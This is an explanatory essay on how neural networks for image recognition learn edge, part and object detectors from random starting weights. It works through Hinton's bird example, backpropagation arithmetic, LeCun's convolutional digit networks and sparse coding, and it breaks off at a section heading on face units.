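# How image networks that start from random weights come to detect edges, beaks and other parts

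## A bird recogniser wired by hand, and the claim that a network can learn it

An image-recognition network is a computer program that takes in the pixels of a picture and outputs a category, such as "bird" or "not bird". It consists of many small computing elements, called units, arranged in layers. Numbers pass from each layer to the next along connections, and each connection has an adjustable strength, called its weight. The designers choose the number of units and how they connect, but not the weights, which start as small random numbers. An automatic procedure then adjusts the weights, using a great many example pictures, until the answers are mostly right.

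After such training, some units in the middle layers respond to things that people have names for, such as a curve, a wheel, an eye or a beak, though nobody programmed them to. Researchers have asked since the 1980s how this happens, how common such units are, and how far the methods for finding them can be trusted. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, who received the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, asked a more general question near the start of their Turing lecture, which was how simple units that learn by adjusting connection strengths can form the complicated internal representations needed to recognise an object.

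In October 2025, Geoffrey Hinton described a bird recogniser on the podcast *The Weekly Show with Jon Stewart*. He first described wiring it by hand, choosing the weights himself. He then described starting from random weights, and claimed that training would produce much the same parts. The Singju Post (2025) carries a transcript, and Ludditus' *One more interview with Geoffrey Hinton* has a second text from the video's captions.

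### From pixels to edges

The input to Hinton's imaginary network is the brightness of each pixel, which is a million numbers for a 1,000 by 1,000 image. It is hard to tell from those numbers whether the image shows a bird, because birds can be pale or dark, flying or sitting, and an ostrich may fill the frame while a seagull is tiny in the distance. Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI ID a Cat?* (2025) makes the same point about cats, that a programmer would hardly know how to start describing what all cat photographs have in common.

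Outlines are more dependable. Hinton pointed out that people recognise birds quite well in line drawings, so the units in his first layer detect short pieces of edge, where the image is brighter on one side than the other.

The calculation inside a unit is very small. Karpathy, in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Visual Recognition*, a set of Stanford course notes, describes it as a weighted sum (multiply each input by its weight, add up the products) that may then go through one further simple function. Hinton's edge unit has six inputs: a column of three pixels and, just to its right, another column of three. The connections on the left get large positive weights and those on the right large negative ones. Hinton put no figures on them, so take the simplest choice, +1 for each pixel on the left and −1 for each on the right, and let brightness run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). On a uniform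 grey patch, with all six pixels at 0.5, the sum is

3 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.5 = 0.

With the left column at 0.9 and the right column at 0.1, it is

3 × 0.9 − 3 × 0.1 = 2.4.

Any uniform patch gives 0, however bright, so the unit does not respond to overall lighting. A horizontal edge also gives 0, because the two columns match in every row. A faint edge, 0.6 beside 0.5, gives 0.3.

If the dark side is on the left, the sum is −2.4. The unit then applies the further function, called the activation function, to this sum. A common one is ReLU (short for "rectified linear unit"), which leaves positive sums as they are and replaces negative ones with 0. The result is the unit's activation. Hinton's edge unit therefore has an activation of 2.4 for a strong bright-to-dark edge and 0 for the reverse, so a designer who wants to detect both must add a second unit with the signs swapped. The activation function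 also makes extra layers useful. Without it, each unit in a stack of layers would compute only a weighted sum of the pixels, which a single layer could do.

Engineers designed detectors of this kind for decades. The textbook section *Convolutional Neural Networks*, on artint.info, gives a pair that Roberts published in 1965, which compare diagonal neighbours in a block of four pixels. It also gives the Sobel-Feldman operators. One of these resembles Hinton's two columns, but it has a column of zeros between them and counts the middle row double.

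One such unit covers only one spot, but the network needs edge detectors everywhere in the image, at every orientation and at several scales. Convolution makes this practical. The same small grid of weights, called a filter or kernel, slides across the whole image, and its sums at successive positions form a map of where that kind of edge appears. In a convolutional layer, "unit" usually means one filter together with its map. *Convolutions for Images*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives a small example. The image has six rows and eight columns and is white except for a black band four columns wide. The filter has two weights, +1 and −1, for a pixel and its right-hand neighbour. Its map contains 1 where white changes to black, −1 where black changes to white, and 0 everywhere else. If the image is turned on its side, the map is 0 everywhere because each pixel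 matches its right-hand neighbour.

Convolution assumes that neighbouring pixels are related and that a pattern worth detecting in one place is worth detecting in another. As artint.info explains, a network that connects every unit to every pixel makes neither assumption. It would work just as well if someone shuffled the pixels of all its images in the same way, and it would have to learn about cats at the bottom left separately from cats at the bottom right.

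### From edges to a beak, a head and a bird

Seen from the side, a beak is roughly two nearly horizontal lines that meet. Hinton's next unit has strong positive connections from three edge units along the lower line and three along the upper line, which slopes down to meet the lower one. He called the shape they form a "pointy thing".

Suppose each edge unit has an activation of 2.4 when its piece of edge is present and 0 otherwise, and all six weights are +1. A complete point gives 6 × 2.4 = 14.4, while a single line, such as a twig or the horizon, gives 3 × 2.4 = 7.2. A bias, which is a fixed number the unit adds to every sum, sets a threshold between the two. With a bias of −10, the point comes to 4.4 and the single line to −2.8, which ReLU turns into 0. A point with one of its six pieces missing still comes to 2.

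The unit still has faults. In fog, each edge unit might reach only 1.6, so the sum is 9.6 − 10, which is negative, and the unit outputs 0 even though a beak is present. The edge units also distinguish bright-above-dark from dark-above-bright, so a unit for dark beaks against the sky would miss a pale beak against dark leaves. More seriously, the unit does not respond only to beaks. A thorn, a pencil tip or the corner of a roof would also give 4.4. Hinton therefore spoke only of "a potential beak".

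Later layers resolve some of the ambiguity. Hinton adds a unit beside the beak unit that responds to a rough circle of edges, a potential eye. A unit in the next layer takes input from both and becomes active when the possible beak and eye are positioned as they would be in a bird's head. (The Singju Post has "bird's flight" here, evidently a mishearing; Ludditus has "head".) This helps distinguish beaks from thorns, which seldom have a circle in the right place beside them. Other units detect a chicken's foot or the feathers at the end of a wing, and a higher unit combines head, foot and wing into "probably a bird". Hinton has also used the example on StarTalk, where the episode page for *The Origins of Artificial Intelligence with Geoffrey Hinton* gives the same sequence of edge, beak and bird's head for the first three layers.

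Each layer also takes in more of the picture than the one before. A unit's receptive field is the region of the image that can affect it at a given position. The edge unit's receptive field is six pixels. Dive into Deep Learning gives an example in which a filter of two by two pixels covers four pixels, and a second filter of the same size, applied to the first one's map, covers nine. With filters of five by five, two layers reach four pixels in every direction from the centre, or 81 pixels in all. Many networks add pooling, which keeps only the largest activation in each small neighbourhood and usually shrinks the map, so that receptive fields grow faster and the exact position of an edge matters less. A unit can respond to a whole beak only if its receptive field is big enough to hold one, so the first layer of a network with small filters cannot contain beak detectors unless the birds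 are tiny in the image.

### Random weights in place of the wiring

Hinton said that wiring all this by hand would take forever. Dive into Deep Learning adds that once filters get larger and networks have more layers, it may be impossible to specify what each filter should do.

Hinton starts again with the same layers and puts small random numbers on all the connections. The network has two outputs, one for "bird" and one for "not bird". It produces 50% for each, whether or not the picture shows a bird.

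Training needs a label for each picture, which is the right answer, and an error, which measures how far the output is from the label. One common measure is the squared difference, so if the label for a bird is 1 and the output is 0.5, the error is 0.25. Hinton began with a way of reducing the error that he said would never work in practice. It raises one weight a little and keeps the change if the output for a bird rises, say from 50% to 50.01%. But a change that helps with one picture can hurt with others, so each trial has to run over a whole batch of pictures, and each weight needs changing many times. Hinton spoke of a trillion weights, which fits the largest language models better than image networks. Image networks usually have millions, but the method would be impractical for them too. Backpropagation avoids separate trials by calculating, for all the weights at once, how a small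 change in each would change the error.

The procedure that uses this information is gradient descent:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope,

where the slope is the rate at which the error rises as that weight rises, and the learning rate is a small number that the designer picks. Sanderson and Pullen (2017), in *Neural Networks*, compare it to walking downhill until the ground stops falling. The place where the walk ends is a local minimum, and there may be lower ground elsewhere.

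The black-band image is simple enough to follow one step by hand. Call the filter's two weights *a* and *b*, and take as the target the map that the hand-made filter (+1, −1) produced. Adding up the squared differences over the whole map gives

error = 6 × [2(*a* + *b*)² + (*a* − 1)² + (*b* + 1)²].

Suppose the random start is *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.1. The error is then 12.18, and the slopes are −2.4 for *a* and 20.4 for *b*. At the textbook's learning rate of 0.03, one step raises *a* to 0.272, lowers *b* to −0.512 and reduces the error to 5.30. In one run printed in Dive into Deep Learning, ten such steps from a random start ended at 1.04 and −0.93, very close to the hand-designed filter.

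The target at every position in this example was the output of a finished edge detector, so the training data already specified what an edge is, and the result doesn't demonstrate Hinton's claim. His bird network gets only one label with each picture, bird or not, and no information about edges or beaks. He claims that this is enough. After a month of training, he said, the network will contain edge detectors, "little beak detectors" and eye detectors. It will also contain units where "it's very hard to see what they are", though he takes them to respond to combinations of things like beaks and eyes.

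### What the claim says, and how to test it

In the WBUR radio interview *The ‘Godfather of AI’ says we can’t afford to get it wrong*, Hinton recalled that for a long time most computer scientists thought a network with random connection strengths could never learn anything complicated. They believed that complicated learning needs a lot of innate structure.

Researchers often say that features such as the beak detector "emerge", meaning that the designer did not specify them. The word does not imply that the features appeared suddenly or that nobody could explain them. In *Nature*, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) called it the key aspect of deep learning that human engineers do not design the layers of features. The designer still makes many choices, including the size of the filters, the number of layers, the sharing of weights across the image, and the training pictures and labels. A filter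 five pixels wide can only respond to small, local patterns, whatever the training data, so the design mostly explains why a first layer ends up full of them. If those patterns are edges, that needs another explanation.

The features a network learns need not be edges. In 3Blue1Brown, his series of animated mathematics lessons, Sanderson uses a small network that recognises handwritten digits. He hoped to find edges in the weights of the second layer, but they showed "strange blobby shapes" instead. That network is old-fashioned and has no convolution, so it is weak evidence about modern ones, but it shows that a network can learn a useful task without acquiring the parts a person would have put in. Hinton's podcast interview doesn't settle the question, because he described what one would find but named no network in which anybody had found it. The *Nature* article is more cautious than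 he was in the interview, saying only that the third layer "may" assemble motifs into parts of familiar objects.

"A network learns beak detectors" is really several claims, and they call for different evidence.

1. Do such units exist? To find out, somebody has to mark the beaks in a set of pictures and look for a unit whose activation is high there and low elsewhere. Hinton himself supplied a reason why the search might fail. Earlier in the same interview he described the concept of a spoon, in the brain, as a coalition of neurons, most of which are also active for a fork. If image networks work like that, a beak could have a reliable signature spread over a hundred units without having any one unit to itself.

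2. How many are there? A single beak detector among hundreds of units that nobody can interpret would be a curiosity, and would say little about how the network recognises birds. Any count depends on how strict the test is and on which parts somebody thought to put on the list.

3. Do they respond to beaks, or to something that goes with beaks? Training favours whatever lowers the error, and in photographs of birds a beak nearly always comes with an eye, feathers, and often sky or branches. A unit that responds to any of these will look like a beak detector on ordinary pictures. Telling them apart takes unusual ones, such as a beak on its own, or a bird's head from which somebody has painted out the beak.

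4. Does the network use them? A unit can respond to beaks perfectly while the weights that lead onward from it are close to zero, in which case it contributes nothing to the answer. The direct test is ablation: switch the unit off and see whether the network gets worse at recognising birds.

5. Did training create them? Chance alone produces some detectors. If each of the six weights in Hinton's edge unit is equally likely to start out positive or negative, one random filter in 64 will begin with exactly his pattern of signs, so a first layer of 64 such filters should contain a crude version of his edge detector, on average, before it has processed a single picture. A beak unit is much less likely to arise this way, because six particular weights must come out positive while hundreds of others, from edge units that have nothing to do with beaks, must not drown them out. Still, anyone who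 searches enough random units for the one that responds most to beaks will find a winner, so a beak detector in a trained network means little until somebody has run the same search on the network as it stood before training.

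## How backpropagation turns random weights into features (1980 to 1998)

### The neocognitron

*Neocognitron* (Fukushima, 1980) described a network that learned a hierarchy of visual features without labels, six years before backpropagation appeared in *Nature*. Fukushima based the network's structure on a proposal by the physiologists Hubel and Wiesel that the visual cortex works in stages, with cells in later stages responding to more complicated features over a larger region.

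The input is a grid of 16 by 16 light sensors. Three stages follow, each with a layer of S-cells and then a layer of C-cells. The S-cells detect features, and only their incoming weights can change. They are grouped into what Fukushima called planes, in which all the cells have the same incoming weights but receive input from different places. Later writers would call the shared weights a filter and the plane's responses a feature map. Each C-cell takes input from a small cluster of S-cells in one plane and responds strongly if any of them does, so it keeps responding when the pattern moves a little. Pooling in modern networks does a similar job.

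Learning works by competition. When a pattern appears, the procedure finds the most active S-cell in each small region, keeps at most one winner per plane, and strengthens the winner's incoming weights in proportion to the activity arriving on them. Every other cell in the plane gets the same changes. The competition matters because without it, connections would keep strengthening unchecked. Hinton told The Weekly Show with Jon Stewart about a rule Donald Hebb proposed in 1949, which strengthens a connection whenever one neuron fires shortly before another. In simulations with that rule alone, he said, all the connections grew strong and all the neurons fired at once.

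Fukushima presented the digits 0 to 4 to the network twenty times each, at random positions. By the end, each digit activated one cell in the last layer, and that cell responded to no other digit, even when the digits were shifted or somewhat distorted. Learning all ten digits was much harder. It required well-chosen settings and skilful presentation of the digits, and small departures from either disrupted the learning. Fukushima suspected that 24 planes per layer were too few, but his computer lacked the memory for more.

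His sketch of how such a network might recognise an "A" closely resembles Hinton's bird. One plane detects the point at the top, others detect shapes lower down, and a cell in the next stage responds when these are in the right arrangement. But the network learns without using the category "A". Its cells come to respond to whatever recurs in the images, and in photographs of birds, twigs recur as well as beaks. In *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, a 1986 book chapter, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams raised this objection to competitive learning in general, writing that nothing ensures that it produces the features the task needs.

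### One forward pass and one backward pass

The remedy was to use the error in the network's answer to adjust the weights in its middle layers, a procedure called backpropagation. In *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) called a unit "hidden" if the task does not specify when it should be active. The bird recogniser's edge and beak units are hidden because the label specifies only the final answer. David Parker and Yann LeCun had independently found variants of backpropagation.

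Take a network with one hidden layer and one output. Hidden unit *j* has an incoming weight *w*ⱼᵢ from pixel *i*, whose brightness is *p*ᵢ, and a bias *b*ⱼ. It also has an outgoing weight *v*ⱼ to the output unit, whose bias is *c*. The forward pass computes, in this order:

*x*ⱼ = *b*ⱼ + Σᵢ *w*ⱼᵢ *p*ᵢ (total input to hidden unit *j*)

*h*ⱼ = *f*(*x*ⱼ) (its activation)

*z* = *c* + Σⱼ *v*ⱼ *h*ⱼ (total input to the output unit)

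*y* = *f*(*z*) (the answer)

Rumelhart and his co-authors mostly used the logistic function, *f*(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), where later networks often use ReLU. The logistic function maps any sum to a value between 0 and 1, and a sum of 0 to 0.5. Its slope is *f*(*x*) × (1 − *f*(*x*)), which is 0.25 in the middle of the range and close to 0 at either end. If the label is *t*, the error is *E* = ½(*y* − *t*)². The ½ simplifies the formulas that follow.

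The backward pass starts from the answer and computes:

*D* = (*y* − *t*) × *y*(1 − *y*)

slope for *v*ⱼ = *D* × *h*ⱼ

*d*ⱼ = *D* × *v*ⱼ × *h*ⱼ(1 − *h*ⱼ)

slope for *w*ⱼᵢ = *d*ⱼ × *p*ᵢ

*D* is the rate at which the error rises as *z* rises, and *d*ⱼ is the rate at which the error rises as *x*ⱼ, the total input to hidden unit *j*, rises. The third line carries the error backwards by multiplying three rates. The unit's activation changes with *x*ⱼ at the rate *h*ⱼ(1 − *h*ⱼ), *z* changes with the activation at the rate *v*ⱼ, and the error changes with *z* at the rate *D*. If a hidden unit feeds several units in the next layer, its *d* is the sum of one such product for each of them, and the calculation can then repeat for the layer below. Gradient descent then uses the slopes as before.

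Hinton's trial method tests the weights one at a time, so it takes about *N* runs for *N* weights. Backpropagation needs one forward and one backward pass, and Rumelhart and colleagues showed that the backward pass has the same computational complexity as the forward one. A network with a million weights therefore needs two passes instead of about a million runs. Each run also takes longer in a bigger network, so the total work of the trial method grows roughly with the square of *N*.

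### Why the weights must start out different

Suppose two hidden units start with the same incoming weights, the same bias and the same outgoing weight. Their activations are equal for every picture, so the slopes for their outgoing weights are equal. Their values of *d* are also equal, and so are the slopes for their incoming weights. The two units are therefore still identical after the update, and the same argument applies to the next one. Plaut and Hinton (1987) pointed out in *Learning sets of filters using back-propagation* that the procedure is deterministic, so the two units will never differ.

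A hidden layer of a hundred such units would contain only one feature. Plaut and Hinton used the same fact in reverse. Replacing a hidden unit with *n* copies, each with 1/*n* of the original's outgoing weight, leaves the network's answers exactly the same.

Small random starting weights solve the problem. The weights only have to differ, and randomness is an easy way to make them differ. Fukushima set his starting weights without randomness, using a formula that gave each plane a very weak preference for a different orientation. But that formula builds in a hint of the eventual features by hand, whereas random weights can be chosen without any idea of what the network should find.

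The starting weights should be small because of the factor *h*ⱼ(1 − *h*ⱼ). With large weights, many units start near 0 or 1, where this factor is almost zero and the incoming weights hardly change. When Plaut and Hinton's early training steps were too big, the hidden units also ended up near 0 or 1 for every input and recovered very slowly.

### One training step on six pixels

A small example network takes the same six pixels as the hand-wired edge detector and has two hidden units and one output. The output should be 1 for an edge and 0 for no edge. The training batch has two patches. In the edge patch, the left pixels are 0.9 and the right pixels are 0.1. In the plain patch, all six are 0.5.

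The incoming weights start at random values between −0.03 and 0.03. The outgoing weights are 0.3 for unit A and −0.2 for unit B. The hidden biases are 0 and the output bias is −0.05. Every hidden activation is therefore within 0.01 of 0.5, and the output is 0.4996 for the edge and 0.4999 for the plain patch, as in Hinton's network that outputs 50% for everything.

For the edge, *D* is about (0.5 − 1) × 0.25 = −0.125. For the plain patch it is about +0.125. Unit A's *d* is therefore −0.125 × 0.3 × 0.25 = −0.0094 for the edge and +0.0094 for the plain patch. Adding the two patches together, the slope for each of A's left-hand weights is

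−0.0094 × 0.9 + 0.0094 × 0.5 = −0.00375,

and for each right-hand weight it is

−0.0094 × 0.1 + 0.0094 × 0.5 = +0.00375.

A learning rate of 10 is far too large for ordinary use, but it makes the result of a single step visible.

| | Start | Change | After one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A, left pixels | 0.02, −0.03, 0.01 | +0.0375 each | 0.0575, 0.0075, 0.0475 |
| Unit A, right pixels | 0.01, 0.02, −0.01 | −0.0375 each | −0.0275, −0.0175, −0.0475 |
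| Unit B, left pixels | −0.01, 0.03, 0.02 | −0.025 each | −0.035, 0.005, −0.005 |
| Unit B, right pixels | 0.02, −0.02, 0.01 | +0.025 each | 0.045, 0.005, 0.035 |

Unit A now has three positive weights on the left and three negative ones on the right, Hinton's pattern for a bright-to-dark edge. Unit B has the reverse pattern, except for one weight that the step was too small to change the sign of. The units changed in opposite directions because A's outgoing weight was positive and B's was negative, so the error falls if A becomes more active for edges and B becomes less active. B's weights moved two-thirds as far as A's because its outgoing weight is two-thirds the size.

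The same thing happens with a larger batch. If it holds *n* edge patches and *n* plain ones, and all the activations are still near 0.5, then for each unit

change in incoming weights ≈ learning rate × *n* × 0.031 × *v*ⱼ × (average edge patch − average plain patch).

The part in brackets is a picture, with one number for each pixel, and every hidden unit's weights move towards it or away from it. The picture is the average of the patches with one label minus the average of the patches with the other, so it comes from the training data and the update rule, and nobody supplied it by hand.

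The outgoing weights barely change in this first step because neither unit yet responds differently to the two patches. In the second step, A's outgoing weight grows to about 0.32 and B's to about −0.21. Because these weights are now larger in magnitude, the next changes to the incoming weights are larger too. The gain in accuracy is tiny at first. After one step, the output is 50.3% for the edge and 50.1% for the plain patch.

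### How hidden units come to differ in kind

If this small network had a hundred hidden units, the first training step would change each unit's weights by a multiple of the same picture, an edge detector. The random starting weights would make these changes differ only in sign and size. A bird recogniser needs to detect edges at many orientations, and then points and circles, but this step does not produce detectors for them.

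Subtracting averages can also go wrong. If the plain patches were mostly bright sky, at 0.8, the difference would be +0.1 on the left and −0.7 on the right, and unit A would mainly detect dark pixels on the right. If half of the edges were bright on the left and half on the right, the average edge patch would be plain grey and the difference would vanish, even though each edge was sharp. The method would work even worse on whole photographs, because birds can be anywhere in the frame, and subtracting the average of the other photographs from the average bird photograph would leave a blur with no beak. It also relies on somebody having labelled each patch "edge" or "no edge", and the bird network has no such labels.

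Hidden units become different from each other for several reasons. One is that the network has multiple outputs. With ten outputs, each hidden unit has ten random outgoing weights, which set the proportions in which its first step mixes ten pictures, so different units start off in different directions. Another is the activation function. A ReLU unit has a slope of 1 for the patches that activate it and 0 for the rest, so only patches that already activate it can change its weights, and those patches depend on the random start. The error also changes during training. Once the network gets some patches nearly right, (*y* − *t*) is close to 0 for them, and the sum over the batch consists mostly of the patches it still gets wrong.

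Plaut and Hinton trained a network to decide whether a noisy tone was level or rose at the beginning. Its 54 inputs represented the energy in six frequency bands at nine moments, and it had 24 hidden units. After 10,000 batches of 25 examples it was right 97.8% of the time, which they thought very close to the best possible. Each hidden unit covered several combinations of pitch and starting time, and every combination was covered by several units. Plaut and Hinton called this an "ecology", in which each filter fills a niche that the others leave. They said a person would find such a set of filters hard to design because the best value of each weight depends on the value of every other weight.

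The hundred-unit version of the six-pixel network would never need such a division of labour, so it can't show how one arises. Most theories of the later stages of training that address this question appeared after 2013.

### What Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams found in the hidden units

The *Nature* paper described two tasks in which the learned features are visible in the weights. In the first, the network received a row of six inputs, each on or off, and had to decide whether the row was symmetrical about its middle. No single input provides any evidence of symmetry, so a network without hidden units cannot do the task. The weights started at random values between −0.3 and 0.3. After 1,425 sweeps through all 64 possible rows, the network had learned to solve the task with only two hidden units.

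The incoming weights of one unit were 14.2, −3.6, 7.2, −7.2, 3.6 and −14.2, from one end of the row to the other. Weights in mirror-image positions cancel each other, so a symmetrical row gives a total of 0, and a negative bias keeps the unit off. The sizes are roughly in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4, so each of the eight possible half-rows gives a different sum and only its own mirror image can cancel it. For instance, the half-row on-off-on gives 14.2 + 7.2 = 21.4, and only the same pattern mirrored on the other side gives −21.4. The second unit has the same weights with the signs reversed. Any row that isn't symmetrical therefore turns on one unit or the other, and that unit turns the output off.

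Another run, which Rumelhart and colleagues described in the book chapter, took 1,208 presentations of each row and ended with the same ratio. They had not thought of this solution and found it more elegant than the ones they had considered. It is good evidence that the procedure can produce a feature that its designers did not have in mind and that has no everyday name.

The second task used two family trees with the same structure, one English and one Italian, each containing twelve people. The network had to complete statements such as "Colin has aunt ...". Each of the 24 people had a separate input unit, so nothing in the input indicated anyone's age, nationality or parents. These 24 inputs fed a layer of six hidden units, and further layers produced the answer.

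Rumelhart and colleagues trained the network on 100 of the 104 true statements and then examined the weights into the six units. One unit mainly distinguished English from Italian people. Another encoded a person's generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. Most of the others ignored nationality, so a person and their counterpart in the other tree produced very similar patterns. These features reduce the error because each applies to many statements. For example, anyone's father belongs to the generation before theirs, so a unit for generation helps with many more statements than a unit for Colin alone would. The network also completed the four statements it had not been trained on, which is encouraging, though four is a very small test.

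To make the weights easier to read, they had shrunk every weight by 0.2% after each update. A weight that doesn't help reduce the error fades away, and the size of each remaining weight indicates how useful it is. Reading features from the weights was also practical because each unit had only 24 inputs, each standing for a named person. A beak unit in the fourth layer of an image network, by contrast, takes its inputs from other hidden units, so its weights mean little until somebody has worked out what those units respond to.

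Plaut and Hinton's second example shows that a network trained to detect edges need not learn hidden units that look like edge detectors. They trained a network with 18 hidden units to report the position and orientation of a single straight edge in an image of 15 by 15 pixels, and it learned the task almost perfectly. Each edge activated many hidden units, and each unit helped detect many edges. Many units had a positive centre and a negative surround, or the reverse, like cells in the retina. Their weights also spread across the whole image. Plaut and Hinton explained that there was no reason to restrict a unit to one small part of the image, since there was never more than one edge present.

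A random start might also lead gradient descent into a poor local minimum. The book chapter tested this on "exclusive or", where the output should be 1 if exactly one of two inputs is on. In hundreds of runs, the network got stuck twice. The *Nature* paper reported poor local minima only in networks with barely enough connections for the task, and suggested that extra connections open up ways around the barriers. More hidden units can also speed up learning. On a task of memorising 20 random pairs of patterns, Plaut and Hinton's network took 212 sweeps with 10 hidden units and 121 with 100, once they had scaled the learning rate to the number of connections entering each unit. They suggested that some of the extra units may happen to detect something useful. If so, training works partly by finding and strengthening units whose random starting weights happened to be useful.

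### LeCun's digit networks

Handwritten digits were the first practical test of backpropagation on images. Hinton, Srivastava and Swersky explain in their lecture slides, *Neural Networks for Machine Learning*, that a network without hidden units in effect has one rigid template for each digit. Handwriting varies far too much for such templates to work, so the network has to learn the features that digits are made of.

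In *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, LeCun, Boser and colleagues (1989) trained a network on digits from American zip codes. Each digit had already been separated from its neighbours and scaled to 16 by 16 pixels. They trained every connection by backpropagation, whereas an earlier system from 1989 had hand-chosen weights in its first few layers. The network had a 1% error rate when it could reject about 9% of the digits as too uncertain.

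The designers still built constraints into the network's wiring. Each unit in the first hidden layer takes input from one small patch, so it cannot learn image-wide filters like those in Plaut and Hinton's edge network. Units at different places also share their weights, as convolution requires. LeCun and Bengio, in *Convolutional Networks for Images, Speech, and Time-Series*, described this as forcing a set of units to have identical weights, so that their outputs form one feature map.

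Units in the same map can share identical weights without the problem described in the argument about symmetry, because each unit receives input from a different patch and so their activations differ. Different maps still need different starting weights, so these are set randomly.

Sharing needs only a small change to backpropagation. The *Nature* paper had already described this change for networks that run the same layer several times. The backward pass computes a slope for each copy of a weight as if the copies were independent. The procedure then averages these slopes and changes every copy by the same amount, so that the copies stay equal. In a bird recogniser, a beak at the top left of one photograph and a beak at the bottom right of another would both adjust the same weights, and the resulting detector would work across the whole image, even where no beak has yet appeared. Fukushima's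 planes had the same property, because a winner's changes went to every cell in its plane, but backpropagation used the error in the answer to determine the changes.

Sharing weights also leaves far fewer numbers to learn. *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (1989), another paper from LeCun's group, argued that such constraints from the task can greatly improve a network's performance on new examples. The first hidden layer of its network has 12 maps of 8 by 8 units, and each unit receives input from a patch of 5 by 5 pixels. Because the units in each map share the same 25 weights, the layer's 768 × 25 = 19,200 connections from the image use only 12 × 25 = 300 different weights. The whole network has 1,256 units and 9,760 adjustable numbers.

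By 1998 LeCun, Bottou, Bengio and Haffner had enlarged the design into a network called LeNet-5. Its first layer slides six 5 × 5 filters over a 32 × 32 pixel image, so each filter has 28 × 28 = 784 positions. Each filter has 25 weights and a bias, so the layer's 122,304 connections share 6 × 26 = 156 adjustable numbers.

The error rates of these networks show that learned layers could replace hand-made ones for digits, but not what the maps detected. Digits also have no parts as distinctive as a beak, and recognizing birds in photographs required far more computation and data than reading zip codes. Hinton recalled on the podcast that he and his colleagues thought in 1986 that they knew how to make smart systems, and "were very disappointed when it didn't work". He said the procedure was right, but it needed perhaps a million times more computation, and a similar increase in data, to do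 much better than other approaches to vision.

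## Edges and object parts learned from photographs (1996 to 2015)

### Edge filters from a sparse code

Photographs can give rise to edge filters even when nobody labels them. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, wanted to explain why many cells in the visual cortex respond to a short edge or bar at one place, one orientation and one scale. They described each small patch of a photograph as a sum of standard pictures, called basis functions:

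patch ≈ *a*₁*φ*₁ + *a*₂*φ*₂ + *a*₃*φ*₃ + ...

The pictures *φ* are the same for every patch, while the coefficients *a* differ from patch to patch. A code is sparse if each patch needs only a few coefficients that are far from zero. To find pictures that allow this, Olshausen and Field minimised

cost = Σ (patch − reconstruction)² + *λ* Σᵢ *S*(*a*ᵢ/*σ*),

where the first sum runs over the pixels, *σ* is a scaling constant and *λ* sets how much sparseness matters. One of the functions they used for *S* was log(1 + *x*²). With *σ* = 1, a patch that uses one coefficient of 1 costs log 2 = 0.69. A patch that uses two coefficients of 0.71 has the same total squared activity but costs 2 × log 1.5 = 0.81, so the code that concentrates the activity is cheaper.

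Without the second term, many sets of pictures would do equally well. Enough single pixels, for instance, can reconstruct any patch perfectly. But it takes dozens of them to describe an edge that crosses the patch, while a picture of an edge in the right place describes most of it with one coefficient.

Learning alternates between two steps. The first holds the pictures fixed and finds the coefficients that minimize the objective for a patch. The second adds a little of what the reconstruction missed to each picture, in proportion to that picture's coefficient. A picture used in many patches therefore gradually comes to resemble what those patches have in common.

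Olshausen and Field set 192 pictures to random values and trained them on 16-by-16-pixel patches from ten photographs of the American northwest. They had first filtered the photographs to even out coarse and fine detail. After about 400,000 patches, the vast majority of the pictures had become oriented patterns, each confined to a small part of the patch. Together, these patterns covered the available positions, orientations and scales.

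Principal components analysis, an older method, finds uncorrelated pictures that capture as much of the variation between patches as possible. These pictures spread across the whole patch, and they look the same when the method is applied to noise with the same mixture of coarse and fine detail as natural scenes. Learning edges therefore depends on structure that correlations between pairs of pixels do not capture. Olshausen and Field also tested their algorithm on artificial images made from known ingredients, such as isolated pixels or full-width stripes. It recovered those ingredients, so it has no built-in preference for edges. They considered the edge result unsurprising because natural images contain localised, oriented structures.

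### From edges to parts of faces and cars

Olshausen and Field's sparse coding had only one layer, and they left the later stages of vision as an open problem. In 2006, Hinton, Osindero and Teh introduced layer-by-layer pretraining, a way to train deeper stacks. It trains the first layer on unlabeled images, freezes its weights, and then trains the second layer on the first layer's activations. Each later layer is trained the same way on the output of the layer below. They called the resulting stack a deep belief network.

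*Convolutional Deep Belief Networks for Scalable Unsupervised Learning of Hierarchical Representations* (Lee, Grosse and colleagues, 2009) added shared weights and pooling, which made the method practical for images of about 200 by 200 pixels. The network is a stack of restricted Boltzmann machines. Each machine has one layer for the data and one for hidden units, with connections between the layers but not within them. Its weights define a probability for every combination of data and hidden activity, and training adjusts them to make the real images more probable. Lee and colleagues also added a term that keeps each hidden unit's average activation low, for the same reason that Olshausen and Field penalised spread-out activity.

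When trained on photographs of natural scenes, the 24 filters in the first layer became oriented edge detectors. When Lee and colleagues removed the sparsity term, the filters did not learn oriented edges, so photographs alone were not enough to produce them. Many of the 100 second-layer units responded to contours, corners and angles, which are similar to Hinton's "pointy thing". When trained on handwritten digits, the first layer learned pen strokes and the second learned larger pieces of digits, whereas Sanderson's small digit network had not learned such parts.

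In a further experiment, Lee and colleagues kept the first layer they had trained on natural scenes and trained two more layers on up to 100 images from a single category, such as faces, cars, elephants or chairs. The second layer learned features that corresponded to parts of the object, and the third combined them into features closer to the whole object. To measure how specific these features were, they trained separate networks on faces, motorbikes and cars and tested how well each feature alone distinguished its network's category from the other two. They scored each feature by the area under its precision-recall curve, which is 1 if every picture of the right category activates the feature more strongly than every other picture.

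| Average score of single features | Faces | Motorbikes | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Second layer | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Third layer | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.87 |

Selecting a hundred pictures of faces amounts to labelling the whole set, even though nobody marked where the face or eyes were in each image. A network that receives only faces has little else to model. Lee and colleagues partly answered this objection by training on a mixture of cars, faces, motorbikes and aeroplanes. Some second-layer features then belonged to one category and others were shared, and the third layer was again more specific. Tidy pictures from four categories still differ greatly from ordinary photographs, in which a beak may take up a hundredth of the frame.

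### A face unit from ten million video frames

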